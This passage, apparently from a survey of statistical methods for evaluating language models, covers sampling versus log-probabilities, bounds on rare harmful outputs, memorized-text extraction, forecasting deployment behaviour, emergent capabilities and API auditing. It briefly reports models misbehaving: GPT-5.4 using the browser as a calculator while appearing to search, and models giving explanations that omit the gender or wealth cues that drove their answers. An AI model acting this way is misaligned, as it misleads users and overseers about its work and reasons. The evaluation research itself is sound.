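Other parts of the product can also make the answers users receive differ from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.97 and "no" with probability 0.03. If the product uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, "yes" alone exceeds the threshold, so users never get a "no". The filters and hidden instructions that Michaelov and colleagues describe can increase the difference.

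Sampling from the product takes all of this into account, but repeated samples may not be fully independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that results from commercial interfaces varied between runs even at temperature zero, by as much as if its 5,000-item test had far fewer independent items. The paper attributes this to technical choices that affect groups of requests together, such as how the provider batches them. The same may happen at other temperatures, so an evaluator should spread the samples over several sessions and check whether the sessions differ.

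### A study that took both readings

Rastogi (September 2026) took both readings on the same questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Rastogi gave six open models a question and short profiles of several candidate answers. Each model chose one candidate and named something missing from the profile of another. Rastogi then added the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asked again with greedy decoding.

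In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death in 2010, the model switched to that film. It did not switch when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or put either sentence in the profile of a third film that the model had not mentioned.

In addition to recording each model's choice, Rastogi asked the model for a single letter and measured the probability of every candidate's letter. These measurements were complete for four of the six models. For a fifth, they were complete in 55.4% of cases with four candidates and 32.8% of cases with six. They failed in all 425 cases for the sixth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because its first token always opened a block of reasoning. Rastogi could still read that model's choices from its text.

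The table gives four of the twelve comparisons. Each count is the number of questions on which the model switched to the edited candidate under only one of the two edits. The last column gives the difference in that candidate's probability between the two edits, with its 95% confidence interval.

| First edit compared with second edit | Switched only after the first | Switched only after the second | Difference in probability |
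|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate (four candidates) | 25 | 7 | +0.038 (0.012 to 0.064) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned candidate (four candidates) | 17 | 6 | +0.035 (0.015 to 0.056) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate (six candidates) | 51 | 25 | −0.015 (−0.040 to 0.010) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate (six candidates) | 36 | 9 | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.007) |

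The two readings agreed in direction in all six comparisons of the sentence's content but disagreed in four of the six comparisons of its placement. In three of those four, the interval for the probability included zero, so chance could explain the disagreement. Chance is a less likely explanation in the last row, where both readings gave clear but conflicting results.

Rastogi tested three explanations for the conflict and found support for none. The first was that the rejected candidate started with a higher probability and had less room to rise, but adjusting for this made the gap larger. The second was that choices depend on a candidate's lead over its best competitor, but that lead moved in the same direction as the probability. The third was that a few large changes had dominated the average, but more questions moved down than up.

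The forced reading also used a different prompt from the one that produced the choice. An early version of the prompt put the request for a letter in a separate message. On the one model for which Rastogi kept both versions, the probability of the edited candidate differed between the two by a factor of ten or more in at least 178 of 504 cases.

The probabilities had a modest advantage in detecting the effect of what the sentence said. Their 95% intervals excluded zero in all six comparisons, while the equivalent intervals for the choices excluded the no-effect value in five. The probability results also used fewer questions, for example about 300 instead of 380 in the first row. Only two of the six results for choices remained significant after Rastogi's correction for making twelve comparisons, but that correction was not applied to the probabilities.

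Extracting the model's choices from its text also introduced errors. In 17.1% of the responses he could check, Rastogi's first extraction program returned the candidate that the model had just rejected. With that program, six of the twelve comparisons would have remained significant after correction, instead of four.

### Which reading fits which question

Whether an evaluator needs probabilities depends on whether the estimand belongs to the bare model or to the behaviour that users meet.

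| Question | What it concerns | Reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give one text a higher probability than another, even if it would write neither? | Bare model | String scoring |
| How close is an immediate one-word decision? | Bare model | Log-probabilities, added up over the possible wordings |
| How firmly does one particular chain settle the answer? | Bare model, given that chain | Log-probability after the chain |
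| Does the model still produce harmful replies that a filter blocks? | Bare model | Samples or string scoring without the filter |
| How often does a reasoning model approve an applicant? | Behaviour users meet | Repeated samples at the product's settings |
| How much does the applicant's age change that rate? | Behaviour users meet | Repeated samples for both versions of the prompt |
| How often do users receive a refusal? | Behaviour users meet | Samples from the whole product, counted by meaning |

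For the last three questions, an evaluator without log-probabilities can still measure the right thing by sampling many answers, with some loss of precision. One greedy answer is not enough, because it follows a single chain and gives no rate. For the first question, sampling is impractical when both texts are very unlikely, and asking the model which text it prefers measures something else.

Some safety claims concern both what a model writes and what reaches its users. If a model writes a harmful reply to 5% of requests and a filter blocks 90% of those replies, users receive a harmful reply to 0.5% of requests. The 0.5% figure is the right one for users of that product, but a business that buys the same model without the filter needs the 5% figure.

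## Rare harmful outputs and early warning of new capabilities

Sampling is good enough to measure a rate of 0.5%, but some harmful outputs matter at far lower rates. Deployed models process billions of requests a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If one reply in a million is harmful, a billion requests produce about 1,000 harmful replies. An evaluator who reads 1,000 replies has a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

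### What an evaluator learns from seeing nothing

If a share p of a model's replies is harmful, the chance that n independent replies are all harmless is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate consistent with seeing no harm, at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Replies, all harmless | Highest rate consistent with this | Harmful replies per billion at that rate |
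|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The same equation gives the sample size for finding a rare output. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output at least once, an evaluator needs about three million replies. At 500 tokens per reply, the output would cost $60,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. With a smaller sample, the evaluator can't tell very low rates apart, because the sample average is almost always zero whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

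The bound assumes that the grader catches every harmful reply. If it misses half of them, 1,000 clean results bound the rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. False alarms matter even more at low rates. If one reply in a million is harmful, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful reply, so a person would have to check each flag.

It also matters whether the 1,000 replies answer 1,000 different prompts or the same one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models and collected one greedy answer to each question, then 10,000 sampled answers.

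| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge graded 10,000 answers to each question, so even a very low error rate could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have at least one answer flagged on 63% of the questions. Mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B. However, the judge could make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

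Small changes in wording also had large effects on the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 0.0015 for the worst paraphrase. A thousand sampled answers to the original would almost certainly include nothing harmful, while a thousand to the paraphrase would have a 78% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other wordings of the question safely. They could estimate such small probabilities because they had the models' weights.

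### Scoring a rare text

With string scoring, evaluators can measure the probability of a rare text without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a harmful text has 20 tokens, and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. A single pass then gives the probability of the whole text, about one in a million, with no sampling noise. If the model reasons before answering, this figure covers only one chain of reasoning.

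The weakness of the method is that harm is a set of texts, H, and the evaluator has scored only one of them, y₁:

$$P(H)=\sum_{y\in H}P(y)\;\ge\;P(y_1)$$

Researchers have measured how large the gap can be in memorized text, where they know the exact target. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact next 50 tokens had a probability of 0.143. The versions they found within five token edits of the original had a combined probability of 0.716, five times as much. This is a lower bound because there are too many versions to score, with more than a trillion texts differing from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens.

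An evaluator can't correct for this by multiplying every score by five, because the gap varies widely. For 1,606 passages of the same book, Llama 2 70B gave the exact text a probability below 0.001, but gave the exact and near-exact versions together an average of 0.086. The near-exact versions often differed from the original only in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash. The gap is probably larger for harmful advice, which can take many more forms than a near-copy of a passage.

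Scoring one harmful text can therefore show that a model is risky, but not that it is safe, however low the score. A sample with no harmful replies, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the total probability of a harmful reply, across all wordings. An evaluator who scores one harmful text at one in a million and sees no harm in 1,000 replies to the same prompt knows that this total lies between 0.0001% and 0.3%, a 3,000-fold range.

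### Memorized text

A model that reproduces its training data can leak private information or copyrighted work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes the standard test, which gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether its greedy continuation matches the rest exactly. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) replaced this yes-or-no result with the probability that the model produces the rest of the passage, which takes no more computation.

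In one of their examples, Pythia 12B's greedy continuation matched the first 36 tokens of the target. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so the greedy text departed from the target there and did not return to it. With sampling, the model would produce the whole passage 16.2% of the time. At that rate, 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of producing at least once the passage that the greedy test had counted as safe.

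The table compares the two ways of counting. For Pythia, the last column gives the share of passages that a user could extract with enough attempts. For OLMo 2, it gives the share with a probability of at least 0.001.

| Model and training text | One greedy attempt | By probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Enron emails | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.07% | 16.07% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia, exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
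| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia, within five token edits | 1.62% | At least 2.57% |

The greedy rate can also be too high for a user who gets only a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, a user needed about 17 attempts before the share of emails they had at least an even chance of extracting reached the greedy rate. The greedy test also ranked two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when Hayes and colleagues required the same chance of success from both models, GPT-Neo's rate was higher for every number of attempts.

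A model can match a passage it hasn't memorized, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text from before and after the model's training cutoff. With ten-token continuations, the greedy test matched 7.54% of the older passages. Comparison with the newer text implied that 1.84% would have matched without memorization, or about a quarter of the matches.

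A greedy test can't be made stricter, because a passage either matches or doesn't. With probabilities, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could choose a threshold that only about 0.1% of newer passages would pass. For 50-token continuations, they counted 2.64% of the older passages as memorized by this standard, after subtracting the expected false positives, whereas the greedy test matched only 0.74%.

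They also scored whole books with Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each one with a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, including passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, reaching a 95% chance of sampling a passage that unlikely would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A user could expect to get only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. That 12.3% is the relevant figure for the risk of leaks to users, but whether the weights encode the book is a matter for the 68.5% figure, which sampling could not produce.

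### What text alone shows about production models

For their 2026 paper *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in 2025 without access to log-probabilities. They measured the share of a book that each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. In single runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, that share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.

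The high figures are strong evidence of memorization, since a model could not reproduce most of a novel by chance. The low figure is much harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than how much it memorized. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and decline to rank them. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, which, like the 4.0%, is only a minimum for how much the model had memorized.

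### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

Evaluators can sometimes predict rare behaviour that their tests are too small to show. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, began with the probability that each query in a small test would produce a particular harmful output. Even if no query produces it, some come closer than others, and the highest probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability that the worst of n queries typically reaches, their model is

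$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimated C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵, so using ten times as many queries multiplies the exponent by 5/6. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·², or about 1 in 15,000, for 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 3,000 for 100,000.

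Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models against sets of up to 500,000 queries. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale. The baseline fitted a single bell-shaped curve to all the test queries rather than focusing on the highest ten.

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
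| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 test queries | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one such output, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous direction, 34% of the time. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts as the 50-fold average error, the other 28% were off by a typical factor of at least 3,000.

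Errors in such forecasts need to be measured on a logarithmic or similar scale. The average absolute error was below 0.02, but a forecast of zero would also score well on that measure when the true probability is tiny. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules for probabilities this small, including those between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

Most of these forecasts were for one fixed sentence, so they did not cover paraphrases. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total, and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. This suggests that an evaluator who sees only text could make such forecasts, but would need many more answers from the model.

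All the forecasts assumed that deployment queries would resemble the test queries, and none covered more than a few thousand times as many queries as the test. Angell and colleagues later used the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a fixed sentence, and also reported accurate forecasts of the worst queries. But they predicted results for 70% of their paraphrases from the other 30%, so the forecast covered only about twice as many queries as the test.

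In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) avoided most of this extrapolation by using a very large sample. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, although they were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

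With about 700,000 conversations, the 3/n rule would bound the rate of an unseen behaviour at 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues would expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour if its rate were above 0.003%. Their figure is higher because they assumed the audit needed ten examples to recognize a new kind, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

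Large samples still revealed a change that a smaller, harder test missed. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 produced extremist content on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rise, though only to 1.3. Outsiders can run a version of this method without log-probabilities, but when Williams and colleagues started from public conversations instead of OpenAI's own, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

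Evaluators can estimate the rates of rarer events with fewer calls if the text shows how close each reply came to the event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models write extremely long replies by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of replies exceed one length, 10% of those exceed a second, and 10% of those exceed a third, the chance of exceeding the third is 0.1%. The method produced estimates from as few as 200 replies, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It depends on knowing which replies came closer to the limit, so a grader that returned only "harmful" or "harmless" would not be enough. The estimates apply to artificially generated prompts, not to real use.

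### Sudden jumps in capability

Pass-or-fail scores can hide signs that a new ability is developing, just as they hide rare harms. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that exact-match scores jumped while the underlying token probabilities changed smoothly.

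Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and each new model is slightly better at every token.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Log-probability of the right answer | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | −5.1 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | −3.6 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | −2.2 | Under 0.01% |
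| 0.9 | 34.9% | −1.1 | Under 0.01% |

An evaluator who saw only pass rates might record scores of 0, 1, 3, 11 and 35 out of 100 for five models and conclude that the ability appeared with the fourth, even though the log-probability had risen steadily from the start.

The jump appears partly because the evaluator has too few samples. A score of zero out of 100 is consistent with a pass rate of up to 3%, and the first three models' pass rates are all within that range. With 10,000 sampled answers, an evaluator would expect about 10, 60 and 280 correct ones from those models, and could see the trend by plotting the results on a logarithmic scale.

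Some abilities seem to appear abruptly even on graded scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. Both measures improved sharply once a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together, though in much smaller models. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some jumps might be real.

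Another reply concerns what counts as an ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability is still emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail score but improves gradually on a finer one. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the answer depends on how the score relates to mastery of the task, not only on the score's mathematical form. A computer program that is 90% correct may not run, so a jump in a model's pass rate is real for anyone who needs a working program.

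This matters for safety frameworks, in which AI developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. If the threshold in the example were a 20% pass rate, the fourth model would be below it and the fifth well above. A developer who followed only the pass rate on 100 questions would have had little warning, but extending the log-probability trend from the first three models would have led them to expect the fifth to cross. Du and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this trend alone, and to test often during training.

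The threshold should also specify the number of attempts allowed. The third model succeeds on 2.8% of attempts, but a user who can recognize a correct answer would have a 94% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts.

Without probabilities, an outside evaluator can still give partial credit for the steps a model completes. In the example, the average score would rise evenly from five out of ten tokens to nine. Partial credit is misleading when one step is much harder than the others. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 1% chance of completing the tenth would average 86% but finish the task only 0.6% of the time. A developer could use partial credit to decide when to test more closely, but would need the rate of complete successes to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

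## Estimating probabilities from repeated samples and substitute models

An evaluator who can't read a model's probabilities can estimate them from repeated answers, which costs money. It is cheaper to read the exact probabilities of an open-weight model, but this requires assuming that the closed model behaves similarly.

### The price of a probability

If a model answers "yes" with probability p, the share of "yes" among K independent answers has a standard error of

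$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

When p is near one half, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.05 and 2,500 answers give 0.01. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer costs two cents. The table gives the output cost of estimating the probability for each of 1,000 questions.

| Probability of "yes" | Answers per question for a standard error of 0.05 | Cost | Answers per question for a standard error of 0.01 | Cost |
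|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | $2,000 | 2,500 | $50,000 |
| 0.90 | 36 | $720 | 900 | $18,000 |
| 0.99 | 4 | $80 | 99 | $1,980 |

The $80 option in the bottom row is cheap but imprecise. Four answers hardly distinguish a 0.99 probability of "yes" from a 0.90 probability, because all four would be "yes" 96% of the time at 0.99 and 66% of the time at 0.90.

Input tokens cost $8 per million, so sending 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each 100 times would add $800. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for text it has recently stored, which would reduce the $800 to roughly $30. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists half price for batch requests. If that discount applies to Fable 5.2, the output costs in the top row fall to $1,000 and $25,000. The length of the reasoning affects the cost more than either discount. At 5,000 tokens per answer, the output costs in the top row would rise to $20,000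 and $500,000.

These prices are for estimating each question's probability separately. The average probability over the same 1,000 questions can be estimated with a standard error of at most 0.01 for $50, using about 2,500 calls spread evenly across them. Getting the same precision for every question costs up to a thousand times as much.

### Spending a fixed budget

To estimate an average over a large population of questions, an evaluator should usually ask new questions before repeating old ones, as Miller's formula showed. New questions help less when they resemble each other. Suppose each source, such as a template or a software project, supplies m questions, and scores on questions from the same source have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average then rises by a factor called the design effect:

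$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If answers to questions from the same source have a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 questions from 50 sources give as much precision as 208 independent ones, while 1,000 questions from 200 sources give as much as 556. Both sets cost the same to run. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) checked whether evaluators can predict such differences in precision before paying for a test. On a set of mathematics problems, predictions of relative precision were typically within a few percent. They were typically as close on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, for a typical system and at least two software projects. On SWE-bench, the public results of a handful of other systems were enough to plan the test of a new one.

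An evaluator can also run out of questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions caused 80% of the variance on a 200-question version of MMLU. The best plan roughly halved the error by using every question first, then using the remaining calls to try different wordings of the prompt. Repeating one wording would not reduce the error that wording causes, because every repeat shares it.

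When the set of questions is fixed, some questions need more repeats than others. Neyman allocation, a standard method from survey statistics, assigns answers to each question in proportion to its standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability being estimated. Suppose p is 0.50 for half the questions and 0.99 for the other half, and the budget allows an average of 12 answers per question. The method assigns 20 answers to each question in the first half and four to each in the second, which lowers the variance of the average by 31% compared with an equal split.

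The evaluator doesn't know the probabilities in advance, so they have to spend part of the budget on a pilot. Careless use of the pilot creates bias. Suppose an evaluator asks a question twice, stops if the answers match, and otherwise asks it many more times. If the model gives the safe answer with probability 0.90, both answers will be safe 81% of the time, giving an estimate of 1, and both will be unsafe 1% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. In the other 18% of cases, the estimate will end up near 0.90. The estimate therefore averages 0.97, which makes the model look safer than it is.

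In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this bias by taking at least one new answer to every question after the pilot and by fixing the weight of the pilot results beforehand. They tested the method on six Qwen models, using 1,024 answers from each model to each of 1,418 questions. Compared with taking the same number of answers to every question, the method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% at a budget of eight answers per question and 33.6% at 64. Equal sampling would need about 15% and 51% more calls, respectively, to match those reductions. An evaluator who knew every probability in advance could have reduced the variance by about 60%.

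Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 answers between covering more tasks and repeating selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, their confidence intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many answers to match that.

Repeating each question is more useful when the evaluator is measuring the squared distance between two answer distributions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best number of questions for a fixed budget in a problem of this kind. That number rises when the questions differ more from one another. It falls when multiplying two estimates adds more noise, because only repeats reduce that noise.

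### Pooling similar questions

An evaluator who needs an estimate for each question can also use the answers to the other questions. Suppose the probability of a safe answer varies across questions as Beta(7,3), the distribution with an average of 0.70 from the earlier examples. If the model gives the safe answer to one question in four of ten tries, the raw estimate is 0.40. A hierarchical model treats each question as a draw from the shared distribution and gives an estimate of (7+4)/(10+10), or 0.55. Across all the questions, this halves the average squared error, as would doubling the number of answers per question. In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the shared distribution from the data.

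Pooling can hide exceptions. If the true probability on that question is 0.40, the pooled estimate from ten answers will average 0.55, so the evaluator will underestimate the danger. With 100 answers, the pooled estimate would average 0.43, because the answers to that question would outweigh the rest of the pooled data.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used pooling to test models' explanations, assuming they could not see the models' probabilities. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 tries. After they swapped the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender.

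To measure the effect of changing a concept such as gender, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the change. They scored a model's faithfulness as the correlation between the effects of the concepts and how often the explanations cited them.

Matton and colleagues drew 50 answers to each version of a question, too few to put the observed shares straight into the formula. An answer with a probability of 0.02 has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 tries. If it then appears after the change, the formula divides by zero and the estimated effect is infinite. They instead fitted one regression to all the answers, assuming that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size on different questions. They estimated the correlations with a second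 pooled regression. The table gives the results, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Faithfulness on social bias questions | Faithfulness on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, probably because each test had only 30 questions, with a few concepts in each. More answers to the same questions would therefore probably help little. Log-probabilities would probably not have helped much either, because the models reasoned before answering. If each social bias question had three concepts and two edited versions for each, the test would require 10,500 answers per model, which would cost $210 at Fable 5.2's price and 500 tokens per answer. An evaluator with three times that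 budget should triple the number of questions.

The method was better at finding particular failures. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity in its explanations. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect of the three concepts in the question, but the explanations never mentioned it.

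### Measuring an open model in place of a closed one

Some evaluators avoid repeated sampling by measuring an open-weight model and applying the result to a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages.

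For each model and question, they calculated the log-odds of the two answers from the log-probabilities. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's changes that is explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The table gives the median r² over all pairs.

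| Questions compared | r² for log-odds | r² for the effect of removing text |
|---|---|---|
| All, removing a sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, removing a word | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Right answer is "true" and both models are correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Right answer is "false" and both models are correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

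Much of the 0.718 comes from the models agreeing on which answer is right. On questions that both models answered correctly, one model's log-odds explained only about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Selecting those questions narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers r², but the result is still a reason not to use a substitute to estimate how close a closed model came to a different answer. The 0.168 for single words matters for hidden-cue tests because they often insert just one word.

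A substitute can do much better on some prompts than its average suggests. Chlenski and colleagues examined Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. The 82% is partly due to easy prompts, since simply comparing overlapping words found the right sentence in 63% of that third, and choosing at random would have found it in 29%. Qwen was no more accurate on the prompts where it was most confident.

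Similar internal workings did not guarantee that models gave their answers for similar reasons. The open models' attention patterns, which show how strongly a model weights each part of the text, had a median r² of 0.904 with each other. But these patterns were almost no help in predicting which sentences changed another model's answer.

Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because customers cannot get log-probabilities from those models. Outsiders therefore cannot run this check on the models for which they most need a substitute. They could compare the substitute's probabilities with sampled answers from the closed model, but sampling noise lowers r². If the closed model's probabilities followed a Beta(7,3) distribution, even a perfect substitute would have an r² of only 0.50 with ten answers per question, and 0.91 with 100. The evaluator would have to estimate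 the noise from the repeated answers and correct for it.

Evaluators can also use a substitute model to improve a sampled average without assuming the substitute is accurate. The evaluator samples the closed model on 1,000 randomly chosen questions and runs the substitute on those and many thousands more. If the substitute's average on the 1,000 differs from its average on the larger set, the evaluator adjusts the closed model's average accordingly. A bad substitute makes the adjustment useless but introduces little bias. The gain is small when the evaluator has only one answer per question, because the adjustment reduces only the variance that comes from differences between questions. Those differences account for 9% of the total variance in the Beta(7,3) example, so a substitute with an r² of 0.67 would remove about 6% of the total.

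### Testing whether customers get the model that evaluators tested

After a safety evaluation, a provider might retrain the model, change its hidden instructions, or save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Checking for such changes requires comparing whole answer distributions.

Auditors often repeat a benchmark with greedy decoding, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only the most probable token at each step. Their test measures how similar sampled texts from the service are to texts from a trusted copy of the model, using the self-agreement correction from the sensitivity tests. Long texts almost never match exactly, so the test counts the positions at which two texts contain the same token. To see how large the result could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the texts between the two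 sets and recalculates it.

With 25 prompts and ten texts of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each of the two sources compared, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. For a closed model, an auditor can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference.

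In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) test whether a service runs the same model as a trusted local copy. They send each of 100 prompts to the service only once and draw 100 replies to each prompt from the local copy. They score every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the reply's tokens tend to be. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. A cluster of unusually high or low ranks indicates a different model.

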